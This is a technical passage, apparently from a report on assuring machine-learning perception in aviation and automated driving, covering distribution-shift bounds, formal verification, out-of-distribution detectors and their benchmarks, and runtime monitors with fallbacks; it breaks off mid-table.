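Every bound so far assumes that the test inputs and the operational inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose instead that test inputs come from $P$ and operational inputs from $Q$, but the correct label for each image stays the same. The network is then wrong on a fixed set of images, $A$. Under the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), its error rate is the probability of drawing an image from $A$, which is $P(A)$ in testing and $Q(A)$ in operation.

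The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of inputs:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)|$$

Since $A$ is one such set, the error rate can rise by at most this distance:

$$Q(A) \le P(A) + d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

Take a target of one error in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent test images without an error would support it. Now suppose that 1% of the images in service are of a kind that the test distribution never produces, so that the distance is 0.01. If the network is wrong on half of these and just meets its target on the rest, its error rate is

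$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0051$$

The overall error rate is about one in 200 images, or 51 times the target. Almost all errors come from the unfamiliar 1% of images, so improving the network on familiar images would barely lower the overall rate. Even a network that never erred on familiar images would miss the target unless fewer than one image in 5,000 were unfamiliar. To show with 95% confidence that unfamiliar images are that rare, the developer would have to inspect 15,000 independent images from actual operation and find no unfamiliar ones.

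The bound describes the worst case and can be far too pessimistic. If every image from a new X-ray machine carries a faint noise pattern that the old machine never produced, the distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, yet the network may be equally accurate on images from both machines. The bound therefore can't predict how much accuracy a network will lose at a new hospital, so someone has to measure it there. The bound also doesn't cover changes in the labelling rule, such as a manufacturer deciding to count riders of electric scooters as pedestrians.

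### What MLEAP tested

EASA commissioned the two-year MLEAP project to find out which methods could meet its objectives in practice. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked on three applications. The first transcribes air traffic control speech, with a target word error rate of at most 10%. The second finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. In the third, a neural network has to reproduce the large lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

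In *MLEAP* (2024), Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues computed the same kinds of generalisation bound for small networks that classify pictures of clothing and then for the aviation networks. They report precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks, which include most networks that interpret images. Some measures that researchers use to predict generalisation even predicted the opposite of what the team observed. To correct for unbalanced ACAS Xu data, the team tried creating extra examples and giving some errors more weight in training, but neither clearly improved generalisation. For speech, the team compared seven existing models, then fine-tuned models on Airbus recordings and tested them on both those recordings and a separate collection, according to EASA's full project report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024).

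The work on data drew on more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. No tool the team tried could isolate even a few of these factors. The methods gave usable information on tabular data and images but little on speech. Belkacem and colleagues point out that completeness and representativeness also conflict in training, because a network learns rare cases only if the data over-represent them. Measuring completeness objectively would also require knowing everything that can occur in operation.

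### What a formal proof covers

For robustness, MLEAP compared statistical tests, expert trials and formal verification. Formal verification proves a property for every input in a region instead of sampling a few. A typical property is that no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in any pixel of an image $x_0$ alters the network's label:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h(x_0)$$

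One technique translates the network's calculations into constraints and has a solver search for a counterexample. Another, abstract interpretation, passes a shape that encloses all the permitted images through the network layer by layer. If every output in the final shape has the same label, the property holds. This method scales better than the first, but it sometimes fails to prove a true property because the shape is usually larger than necessary.

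A proof that a network's label stays the same under every small change to an image $x_0$ covers more images than any finite test could, and it excludes any adversarial attack that stays within the permitted change. But it applies only to images close to $x_0$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a proof might allow each to change by 2, while fog can change thousands of them by 50 or more. An image of a runway beside a solar farm isn't a slightly altered version of any image without a solar farm. The proof also establishes only that the label is stable, so if the network mislabels $x_0$, it gives every image covered by the proof the same wrong label.

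Verifiers can also handle some structured changes. MLEAP's experiments included simulated radiation and halo effects, but someone has to describe each effect mathematically first. Some networks with only a few inputs allow proofs over the whole input range, but Belkacem and colleagues found that most provable properties are local. EASA also calls formal methods promising but local, and under its robustness objective, LM-13, it asks for separate sets of OOD and adversarial test cases.

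### The heavy tail

Fixing each failure as it appears works well if a few kinds of failure account for most of the risk. Koopman (2018) illustrated the alternative with two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Each car completes a billion miles of testing, and engineers then fix every problem they saw.

Two hypothetical automated cars each meet a surprise about once per million miles, and each is tested for 1 billion miles. The first car is subject to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Its test turns up each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers remove them all. The second is subject to 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Its test also produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, so the engineers can fix only about 1% of the kinds. The average distance between surprises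 then rises from 1 million miles to about 1.01 million.

This second pattern is a heavy tail, in which very many kinds of event, each extremely rare, together make up much of the risk. Koopman put a question mark after the term when applying it to real roads, and the example is an assumption, not a measurement. Test records can offer some evidence of whether the pattern holds. If most surprises repeat earlier ones, testing is working through a small number of kinds of event, but if nearly every surprise is new, most kinds are still unseen.

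The result also depends on what counts as one kind of failure. If retraining on a fallen ladder also teaches the network to recognise pipes and planks, one repair fixes several failures. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help, but warns that simply driving, failing and fixing may still not be enough if the distribution of those situations has a heavy tail.

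Simulation and targeted tests can make the search much more efficient. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that random tests mostly cover safe cases, because most driving is uneventful. Suppose a car ahead brakes dangerously hard once in 100,000 encounters, and the automated car behind hits it in 20 of 1,000 simulations of that event. The estimated collision rate is $0.02 \times 1/100{,}000$, or one in 5 million encounters, so random testing would need about 5 million encounters to produce a single collision. But this calculation requires someone to have thought of the scenario and to know how often it occurs. A simulator that varies the speed and distance of a braking car will not produce an object that nobody has modelled.

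Fleets do encounter rare objects. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a possible safety argument in which a company monitors its cars closely and responds to near misses before a similar event causes a loss. They add that the argument would have to deal with correlated failures, since one unusual event, such as a power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights, could affect many cars at once. Even a large fleet may also take a long time to encounter a particular kind of rare event. Jones's fleet of 100,000 cars would drive 625 million miles a year, and in Koopman's heavy-tailed example it would encounter any given kind of surprise about once in 160 years.

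If the list is that long, a car has to cope with surprises that engineers haven't addressed. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman relies for much of this on remote assistance, in which a person helps the car through a situation it can't handle, and urges companies to take the effectiveness of that assistance more seriously. The car must still recognise in time that it needs help.

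## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

Systems usually recognise unfamiliar inputs in service with an OOD detector, an algorithm that scores each input and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors leave the frozen network unchanged and calculate the score from values it already computes, either the logits or the features (the values in the layer just before the logits).

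### Scores from the logits

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the network's own top score:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i$$

A detector can flag an input when the network's confidence in its prediction falls below a threshold such as 90%. The confidence score requires no extra computation, but the detector misses every unfamiliar image on which the network is confident.

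The energy score uses the same logits without forcing them to add up to 100%:

$$s_E(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}$$

(Strictly, the energy is the negative of this number.) High values again mean "familiar". Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but raises the energy score by that constant, so the two scores can disagree about the same image. Here are three invented images from the tower camera:

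| Image | Logits (aircraft, vehicle, empty runway) | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | 4.1 |
| A drone | 1, −2, −3 | 94% | 1.1 |
| An aircraft with a tow vehicle beside it | 4, 4, 0 | 50% | 4.7 |

With thresholds of 90% for MSP and 3 for the energy score, MSP misses the drone and flags the aircraft with its tow vehicle, which is an ordinary airport scene. The energy score correctly flags only the drone. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) calls the two kinds of evidence sharpness (how far the best match stands out from the others) and level (how strongly the image matches the categories in absolute terms), and proves that softmax discards the level.

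The energy score is also vulnerable to extrapolation. The odd image described earlier, with logits of 8, 2 and 0, has an energy score of 8.0, which makes it look more familiar than the real aircraft.

### Distances between features

A second family of detectors measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. For the Mahalanobis distance, the developer runs the training set through the network and computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each category and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features vary. The score of an input with features $h(x)$ is its squared distance from the nearest mean:

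$$d_M(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix converts raw differences into something like standard deviations, so a difference of 1.5 in a feature that normally varies by 0.5 counts for more than a difference of 3 in one that normally varies by 2.

The nearest-neighbour score is simpler, being the distance from $h(x)$ to the $k$-th closest training image. It makes no assumption about the shape of a category, which matters if a category has two clusters. For example, if the daytime images of aircraft lie around −3 on some feature and the night images around +3, an image at 0 is at the category's mean. Its Mahalanobis distance is therefore zero, even though no training image is near it, while its nearest-neighbour distance is about 3. But the nearest-neighbour score needs a lot of memory, since storing 2,048 features for each of 1.2 million training images takes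 almost 10 gigabytes.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the Mahalanobis distance depends strongly on the length of the feature vector, so unfamiliar images with short vectors can be mistaken for familiar ones. Scaling every vector to the same length largely corrects this.

A distance measure cannot separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones if the network maps both to the same features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance.

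### Disagreement and reconstruction

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task, for example from different random starting weights. Training pushes them to agree on familiar images, while nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. If network $m$ of $M$ gives the probabilities $p^{(m)}$, and $\bar{p}$ is their average, the disagreement is

$$I(x) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

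where the entropy $H$ measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. Suppose two networks both answer "aircraft 50%, vehicle 50%". Their average is undecided (1 bit of entropy), but so is each network, and the disagreement is zero. If one answers "aircraft 100%" and the other "vehicle 100%", the average is the same but the disagreement is 1 bit. MSP applied to the average would give 50% in both cases.

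An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation as a single network. A less demanding alternative runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Li and colleagues object to using disagreement between predictions to detect unfamiliar inputs, the principle behind both methods. They argue that as training data accumulate, the range of plausible networks shrinks, so their predictions increasingly agree, even on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with three categories, detection got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew.

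Reconstruction error needs a separate network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on familiar images only, in the hope that it will rebuild others badly. With an encoder $E$, a decoder $D$ and an image of $N$ pixels, the score is

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\|x - D(E(x))\|^2$$

When the score is the squared reconstruction error averaged over the whole image, small objects barely affect it. In a 512 × 512 greyscale image, a drone might cover 20 × 20 pixels. If the autoencoder leaves the drone out of its reconstruction, causing an error of 100 grey levels at each of those pixels, the drone adds about 15 to the score. An error of 5 grey levels at every pixel, which a field of fine grass could cause, adds 25. Computing the error separately for each part of the image reduces this problem. Some autoencoders also reconstruct unfamiliar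 images well, so those images receive low scores.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, describes an experimental taxiing system that checks its centreline-finding network with an autoencoder, satellite and inertial navigation, and a conventional vision algorithm. The system's designers wrote that the autoencoder "is not a trusted component" and did not rely on it to enforce safety.

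A more ambitious approach is to model the probability density $p(x)$ of familiar images and flag images with a low density. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why a better density model can be a worse detector. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow one around 2. The correct density model gives −2 and 2 the same score, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks every input correctly. The correct ranking depends on the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density, and familiar data provide an estimate of only the familiar density.

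### Setting a threshold without the unknown

Developers can set the threshold using familiar inputs alone. For example, they can score 10,000 held-out images, choose a tolerable false-alarm rate of 5%, and set the threshold so that it flags the 500 images that look most unfamiliar. At ten frames per second, that rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a working system needs a threshold that flags fewer images or has to combine frames.

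This procedure sets the false-alarm rate but leaves the detection rate unknown. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) likewise notes that developers can measure false alarms and compare detectors on chosen data sets, but cannot get an absolute figure for how many out-of-scope inputs a detector will catch. The exception is a condition that causes a known share of out-of-scope cases and can be checked reliably. In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope cases occur because a vehicle is outside Germany, and a check recognises this 99% of the time, so that check alone catches 49.5% of out-of-scope cases.

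Researchers compare detectors using two measures that require unfamiliar test images. The first is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

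The second measure, FPR@95, describes a detector's performance at a single threshold, but papers define it differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats unfamiliar inputs as the positives. It sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of them, and FPR@95 is then the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) treats familiar images as the positives. It sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass, and FPR@95 is then the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. A developer could set only the second threshold before release, because the first depends on the unfamiliar images themselves.

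Conformal prediction turns the choice of threshold into a guarantee. The developer sets aside $n$ familiar calibration images with unfamiliarity scores $d_1, \dots, d_n$. For a new input $x$, the detector computes

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : d_i \ge d(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and flags the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$. If nine of 999 calibration images look at least as unfamiliar as $x$, then $p(x) = 0.01$. The chance of flagging a new familiar input is at most $\alpha$, whatever the network and whatever the score. A useless score would satisfy the guarantee too, because it says nothing about detection.

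Engineers often use conformal prediction, which replaces the network's single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. For an image with logits of 4 for "aircraft", 4 for "vehicle" and 0 for a third category, the set might contain the first two labels. Like a measured error rate, this guarantee is only an average, so a 95% guarantee can hold even if 5% of images are hazy and the set omits the correct label for every one of them. The set also cannot contain "drone" if the network has no such category.

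Both guarantees require exchangeability, which means that the calibration inputs and the new input must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, but it fails if the system is calibrated on summer images and operated in winter, or if video frames nearly repeat one another. The guarantee about labels therefore doesn't hold for out-of-distribution inputs, which is when a controller or driver would need it most.

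### Finding drift in batches

Some changes are too small to detect in any one image. Suppose grime on a lens raises the unfamiliarity scores by half a standard deviation, and the scores follow a bell curve. A threshold that used to flag 5% of images now flags about 13%, so it still passes most of the affected ones. But comparing a thousand recent scores with a thousand old ones would easily reveal the shift.

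Statisticians call such a comparison a two-sample test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes, for each value $t$, the share of scores below $t$ in each batch, and takes the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D = \sup_t \,|F_{\text{old}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)|$$

With a thousand independent scores in each batch, chance produces a gap above 0.061 only 5% of the time. The grime would produce a gap of about 0.20.

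For whole feature vectors, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)]$$

where $u$ and $u'$ come from the old batch, $v$ and $v'$ from the new one, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. The result is near zero if vectors resemble those in the other batch as much as those in their own. To find out how large a value chance could produce, an engineer mixes the batches, splits them at random many times and recomputes the discrepancy for each split.

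Batch tests are too slow to catch a single unfamiliar input, such as a deer on the road. A daily test at the 5% level will also raise about 18 false alarms a year even without drift, and near-identical video frames increase that number. Comparing each week only with the week before can miss a slow change, so the reference batch should stay fixed.

A statistically clear change in the inputs may be harmless. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) mentions a definition that avoids this problem. A set of images counts as out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses. Applying this definition to recent data would reveal a loss of performance over time, but someone must first label a sample of the data.

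### Benchmarks for image classifiers

OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods under common rules. Its largest test uses 45,000 familiar test images from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The unfamiliar images are split into a "near" group, containing objects that are hard for detectors to distinguish from the known categories, and a "far" group, which includes textures and photographs of plants and animals. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for five methods. The last, ASH, removes a large part of a late layer's activity before computing an energy-type score.

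| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best on every benchmark. They also ran a "full-spectrum" test, in which blurred, corrupted or stylised pictures of known categories count as familiar. On the near group, most methods' AUROC fell by more than 10%; MSP's dropped from 76% to 61%. The detectors were flagging changes in appearance as new kinds of object. In a car, such a detector might reject a foggy image in which the network has correctly found the pedestrian.

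Newer networks have raised the scores on older benchmarks, but Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder. It is drawn from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K. An earlier project relabelled those images and couldn't assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 categories. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined these and kept 655 that clearly show something else, such as a freshwater fish originally labelled "electric ray". With one strong network, the best detector missed 65% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 17% of those in NINCO, a hand-checked set from 2023 that OpenOOD also uses. The lowest miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k among 21 detectors on eight networks was 64.4%.

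Some of the newest detectors use vision-language models, which place images and short texts in a shared feature space, so that a photograph of a runway lies close to the words "a runway". A developer can then list the known categories by name and add a second list of things that don't belong. If $a(x,t)$ measures how well image $x$ matches text $t$, the method NegLabel computes the share of the total match that goes to the known names:

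$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{known}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{t \in \text{known}} a(x,t) + \sum_{t \in \text{other}} a(x,t)}$$

On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the miss rate depended heavily on the second list. With words from a general dictionary, eight models missed 75% of the unfamiliar images on average. With 20 close relatives of each known category, suggested by a language model, they missed 59%. With the actual names of the unfamiliar objects, they missed 14%, and the best model missed 6%. The features were therefore good enough to separate most of the images when the list named the unfamiliar objects. An airport could add drones and solar farms to such a list, but only if someone had anticipated them.

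*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) shows the same gap between easy and hard cases, reporting an AUROC of 97% for a vision-language detector on textures and 84% on NINCO.

A detector's success on one kind of familiar data is also a poor guide to its success on another. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven vision-language detectors on 17 familiar data sets, including birds, food and satellite images. Each detector had an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one of them. Using dictionary words improved a softmax-type score by 13 points on ImageNet but worsened it by 38 points on handwritten digits. Their remedy computes three scores, converts each to a percentile among familiar images and keeps the lowest, so one bad score is enough to flag an image. It lowered the softmax-type detector's average FPR@95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. They advise retesting a detector whenever the familiar data or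 the underlying model changes, which for an airport means testing on its own images.

Benchmarks can also mislabel familiar inputs as unfamiliar. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 33%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, to a test that labelled memos as unfamiliar although the training documents included memos. Retraining without memos raised the same detector's AUROC to 91%.

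### Benchmarks for object detection and driving

An image classifier gives one label per image, while an object detector draws boxes around objects and labels each box. An out-of-distribution score for each box can flag a deer that the detector has labelled a pedestrian. If the detector draws no box around the deer, this method misses it.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticises the usual benchmark for hiding cases where a network overlooks an unknown object, and for including objects from known categories among the supposed unknowns. Its revised test sorts unknown objects into near, far and farther groups by their similarity to known ones. Networks found similar objects more easily but were more likely to give them a known label. They rarely mislabelled dissimilar objects but overlooked them more often. For a car, overlooking an obstacle is worse than mislabelling it, since a planner can still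 brake for a deer labelled "pedestrian".

Other driving benchmarks require a score for every pixel. Fishyscapes inserts foreign objects into ordinary street images, and SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, uses real photographs of unusual objects. On the latter's general anomaly test, MSP flagged 72% of ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. DenseHybrid, a 2022 method that trains on street scenes with pasted-in objects, reduced this to about 10%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 21,000 false alarms in a street image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reports that many false alarms occur along the outlines of ordinary objects, where it is naturally uncertain which side a pixel belongs to. The same review found no benchmark made specifically for unfamiliar objects in lidar data, so researchers evaluate lidar detectors on general driving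 data sets.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues question whether a safety monitor should look for unfamiliar inputs at all. They call an input "out of model scope" if the network's answer to it is wrong, which is what matters for the system. A network can be right about an unfamiliar input, and it makes some errors on familiar ones.

Their experiments covered two network designs and 27 unfamiliar data sets with new objects, altered images or adversarial attacks. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image. Even on the data sets with new objects, this detector typically let through more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. On altered images, it also rejected many correct answers. For example, when they brightened CIFAR-10 images by a factor of two, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so a detector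 that rejected all of these images would discard four correct answers for every error.

The first half of this criticism has a good answer. The safety assessment already allows for the measured error rate on familiar inputs, but that rate doesn't cover unfamiliar ones. Cima and colleagues therefore treat the distribution check as a precondition for any performance guarantee. On this view, an out-of-distribution detector keeps the measured error rate valid and need not catch errors that the rate already includes.

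However, this reply holds only if the detector misses very few unfamiliar images. In the earlier example, the target was one error in 10,000 and 1% of the images were unfamiliar. A detector that caught 90% of the unfamiliar images would still leave an error rate of about six times the target. To meet the target, it would have to catch 99.98% of them.

Li and colleagues argue that current methods can't be relied on to detect unfamiliar inputs because they don't measure whether an input came from another distribution. Logit scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign, and feature distances measure whether the features are unusual. Familiar photographs that contain several objects make a classifier unsure, and no logit score in the study could distinguish striped textures from familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, logit scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar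 images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much information the features contain. It did much better than the ordinary detectors but was not perfect. Much of the difference came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features improved detection by Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points, but the features that helped with one unfamiliar data set made detection worse on others. Balachandran found a similar gap on 19 corrected benchmark settings. A classifier trained on the unfamiliar class reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and every detector that wasn't trained on it scored lower.

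Training a network with examples of unfamiliar objects helps it detect some new objects but not others. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third category for "anything else". It then classed bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. A related technique trains the network to give low-confidence outputs for a large collection of outside images. This improved the detection of most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy on altered images of known objects by more than 10%. For a pedestrian detector that must keep working in fog, the loss of accuracy may therefore outweigh the benefit of the extra alarms.

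Larger models partly address this problem, since they learn features that a small classifier would have discarded. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that simple and elaborate detectors perform increasingly alike as the underlying model grows, which weakens the objection that detectors lack information the classifier has discarded. Even so, the best detector for one 6.7-billion-parameter network in the Fi-ImageNet-1k tests missed 64% of the unfamiliar images.

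Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 whether an algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone, and extended their analysis in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call the task learnable if, with enough familiar examples, an algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best possible detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. The task is not learnable in general. Where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the best decision depends on which kind is more common there, which can't be determined from the training data. Even without overlap, a finite sample doesn't determine exactly where the familiar region ends.

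Detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes learnable under restrictions, for example if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of candidate models is rich enough. The number of possible images from the landing camera is finite, but it has almost 1.9 million digits. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative learnability results become positive if the required amount of data can depend on the unfamiliar distribution. This helps explain why detectors often work in practice, but it is less useful to a developer who must decide when to stop collecting data without knowing that distribution.

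The alternative is to predict the network's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. Developers can choose among the same scores as before by how well they separate right from wrong answers. They can also leave misclassified training images out of the data that define "normal". When Guérin and colleagues left out these images for one monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

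This approach gives developers a target they can measure, but only on labelled inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts it as one part of monitoring for vision-based landing. A monitor that predicts errors well on familiar images may fail on an unfamiliar one for the same reason the network does, so error prediction is more a complement to a distribution check than a replacement for one.

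*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the network's internal features. Researchers first identify the features on which the landing network's position estimate depends. In operation, a monitor discards the estimate if those features are absent, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This could catch an estimate that isn't based on anything relevant in the image. It might not catch a solar farm mistaken for a runway, because the solar farm could activate the same features as a real runway.

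## From an alarm to a safe state

A flag from an OOD detector has no safety benefit until something acts on it. The system has to stop using the network's output and then either get the missing information from another source or continue safely without it. Both steps take time, and false alarms trigger them too.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

The usual architecture has four parts. A perception network interprets the input in normal conditions, a runtime monitor checks the network's inputs and outputs, decision logic determines whether the monitor's flags justify switching to a fallback, and the fallback takes over if they do. In a car, the monitor might flag a camera image, the logic might wait for a second flag, and the fallback might slow the car down using radar alone.

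Control engineers call a version of this the simplex architecture. A complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify runs alongside a simple one that they can. The simple controller takes over before the system leaves the region from which it can still recover. The safety argument depends on the simple controller and the switch, so errors in the complex controller matter much less.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 builds on the same idea. Its 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. A safety monitor compares the function's outputs with preset limits, and if they exceed the limits, a switch hands control to a recovery function. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies this approach to learned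 components, which may behave unexpectedly as long as the architecture keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

Most uses of the standard concern control, where limits are easy to state. For example, a monitor can reject a steering command that would take an aircraft off the taxiway. But it could directly check a network's output that "the runway is empty" only by determining for itself whether the runway is empty. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, therefore extend the pattern to a network's inputs. Their monitor checks whether the network is operating in conditions where its outputs can be trusted.

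Cima and colleagues accept the pattern where it is feasible but doubt that it can replace assurance of the network. There may be no simple, safe fallback. Braking to a standstill, for example, is easy to program but dangerous on an active runway. A monitor may have to be as complex as the network to recognise danger, and engineers would then probably do better to put that complexity into the network itself. The switch can also add failures of its own, which Cima and colleagues see as a common element in the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, not make them less frequent. EASA did not recognise the standard's 2017 version as an acceptable means of compliance.

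The mildest response to an alarm is abstention, in which the system withholds its answer. The system must show that it has done so, so that nobody mistakes a rejected image for an empty road. The landing system in a joint study by the FAA and Daedalean attaches an uncertainty and a validity flag to its outputs. An abstention becomes a referral if a person takes over the case.

Other responses keep the function running in a degraded mode. A car can slow down, and an aircraft can continue its approach on satellite navigation when the camera's output is invalid. An experimental taxiing system by He, Schumann and colleagues switches to a different neural network or a conventional controller when its performance drops, according to Torens and colleagues.

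EASA bases the response on which boundary the input has crossed. If the input is outside the network's ODD but inside the system's OD, as in the earlier example of light rain, other functions take over. If it is outside the OD, the system can't fulfil its function, and EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

### The time budget

A fallback works only if it finishes before the hazard arrives. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$. If the monitor needs $t_m$ seconds to raise an alarm and the switch needs another $t_s$, the car stops after

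$$d = v\,(t_m + t_s) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 52 metres to stop if the monitor takes half a second, the automatic switch takes a tenth of a second and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If a driver who needs five seconds replaces the automatic switch, the stopping distance grows to 150 metres.

When a system approaches a limit gradually, engineers can set the warning early enough to leave time for a response. If a drone climbs at 2 metres per second towards a ceiling of 50 metres and the pilot needs five seconds to react, the warning has to come at 40 metres. Torens and colleagues point out that F3269 leaves the position of such boundaries to the designer. Early warning is often impossible with unfamiliar objects, because the OOD score can jump from normal to extreme in a single frame.

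The logic also has to determine when to switch back to the network. If a score hovers around its threshold, a switch that uses the same threshold in both directions flips back and forth with every frame. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues discuss this "chattering" in their paper on the standard and recommend that functions degrade gradually. A common remedy is to require a clearly lower score for switching back than for switching away. A stricter designer might keep the network off for the rest of the flight once it has left its ODD, but a system that often leaves its ODD would then seldom be available.

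### Eighteen hundred false alarms an hour

Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and falsely flags 5% of familiar ones. Among 10,000 inputs, it raises on average 0.95 real alarms and about 500 false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0019$$

or about 1 in 530. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, and so about 1,800 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.01%.

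Real alarms also arrive in clusters. At this base rate, the camera records an average of 3.6 unfamiliar frames an hour. If each unfamiliar object stays in view for four seconds, or 40 frames, the car meets one about every 11 hours, and the monitor raises 20,000 false alarms in between.

The obvious remedy is to combine frames. Suppose the logic decides every half second on the basis of five frames. If the monitor's errors were independent from frame to frame, the results would be:

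| Rule | False alarms per hour | Chance of catching an object visible in all five frames |
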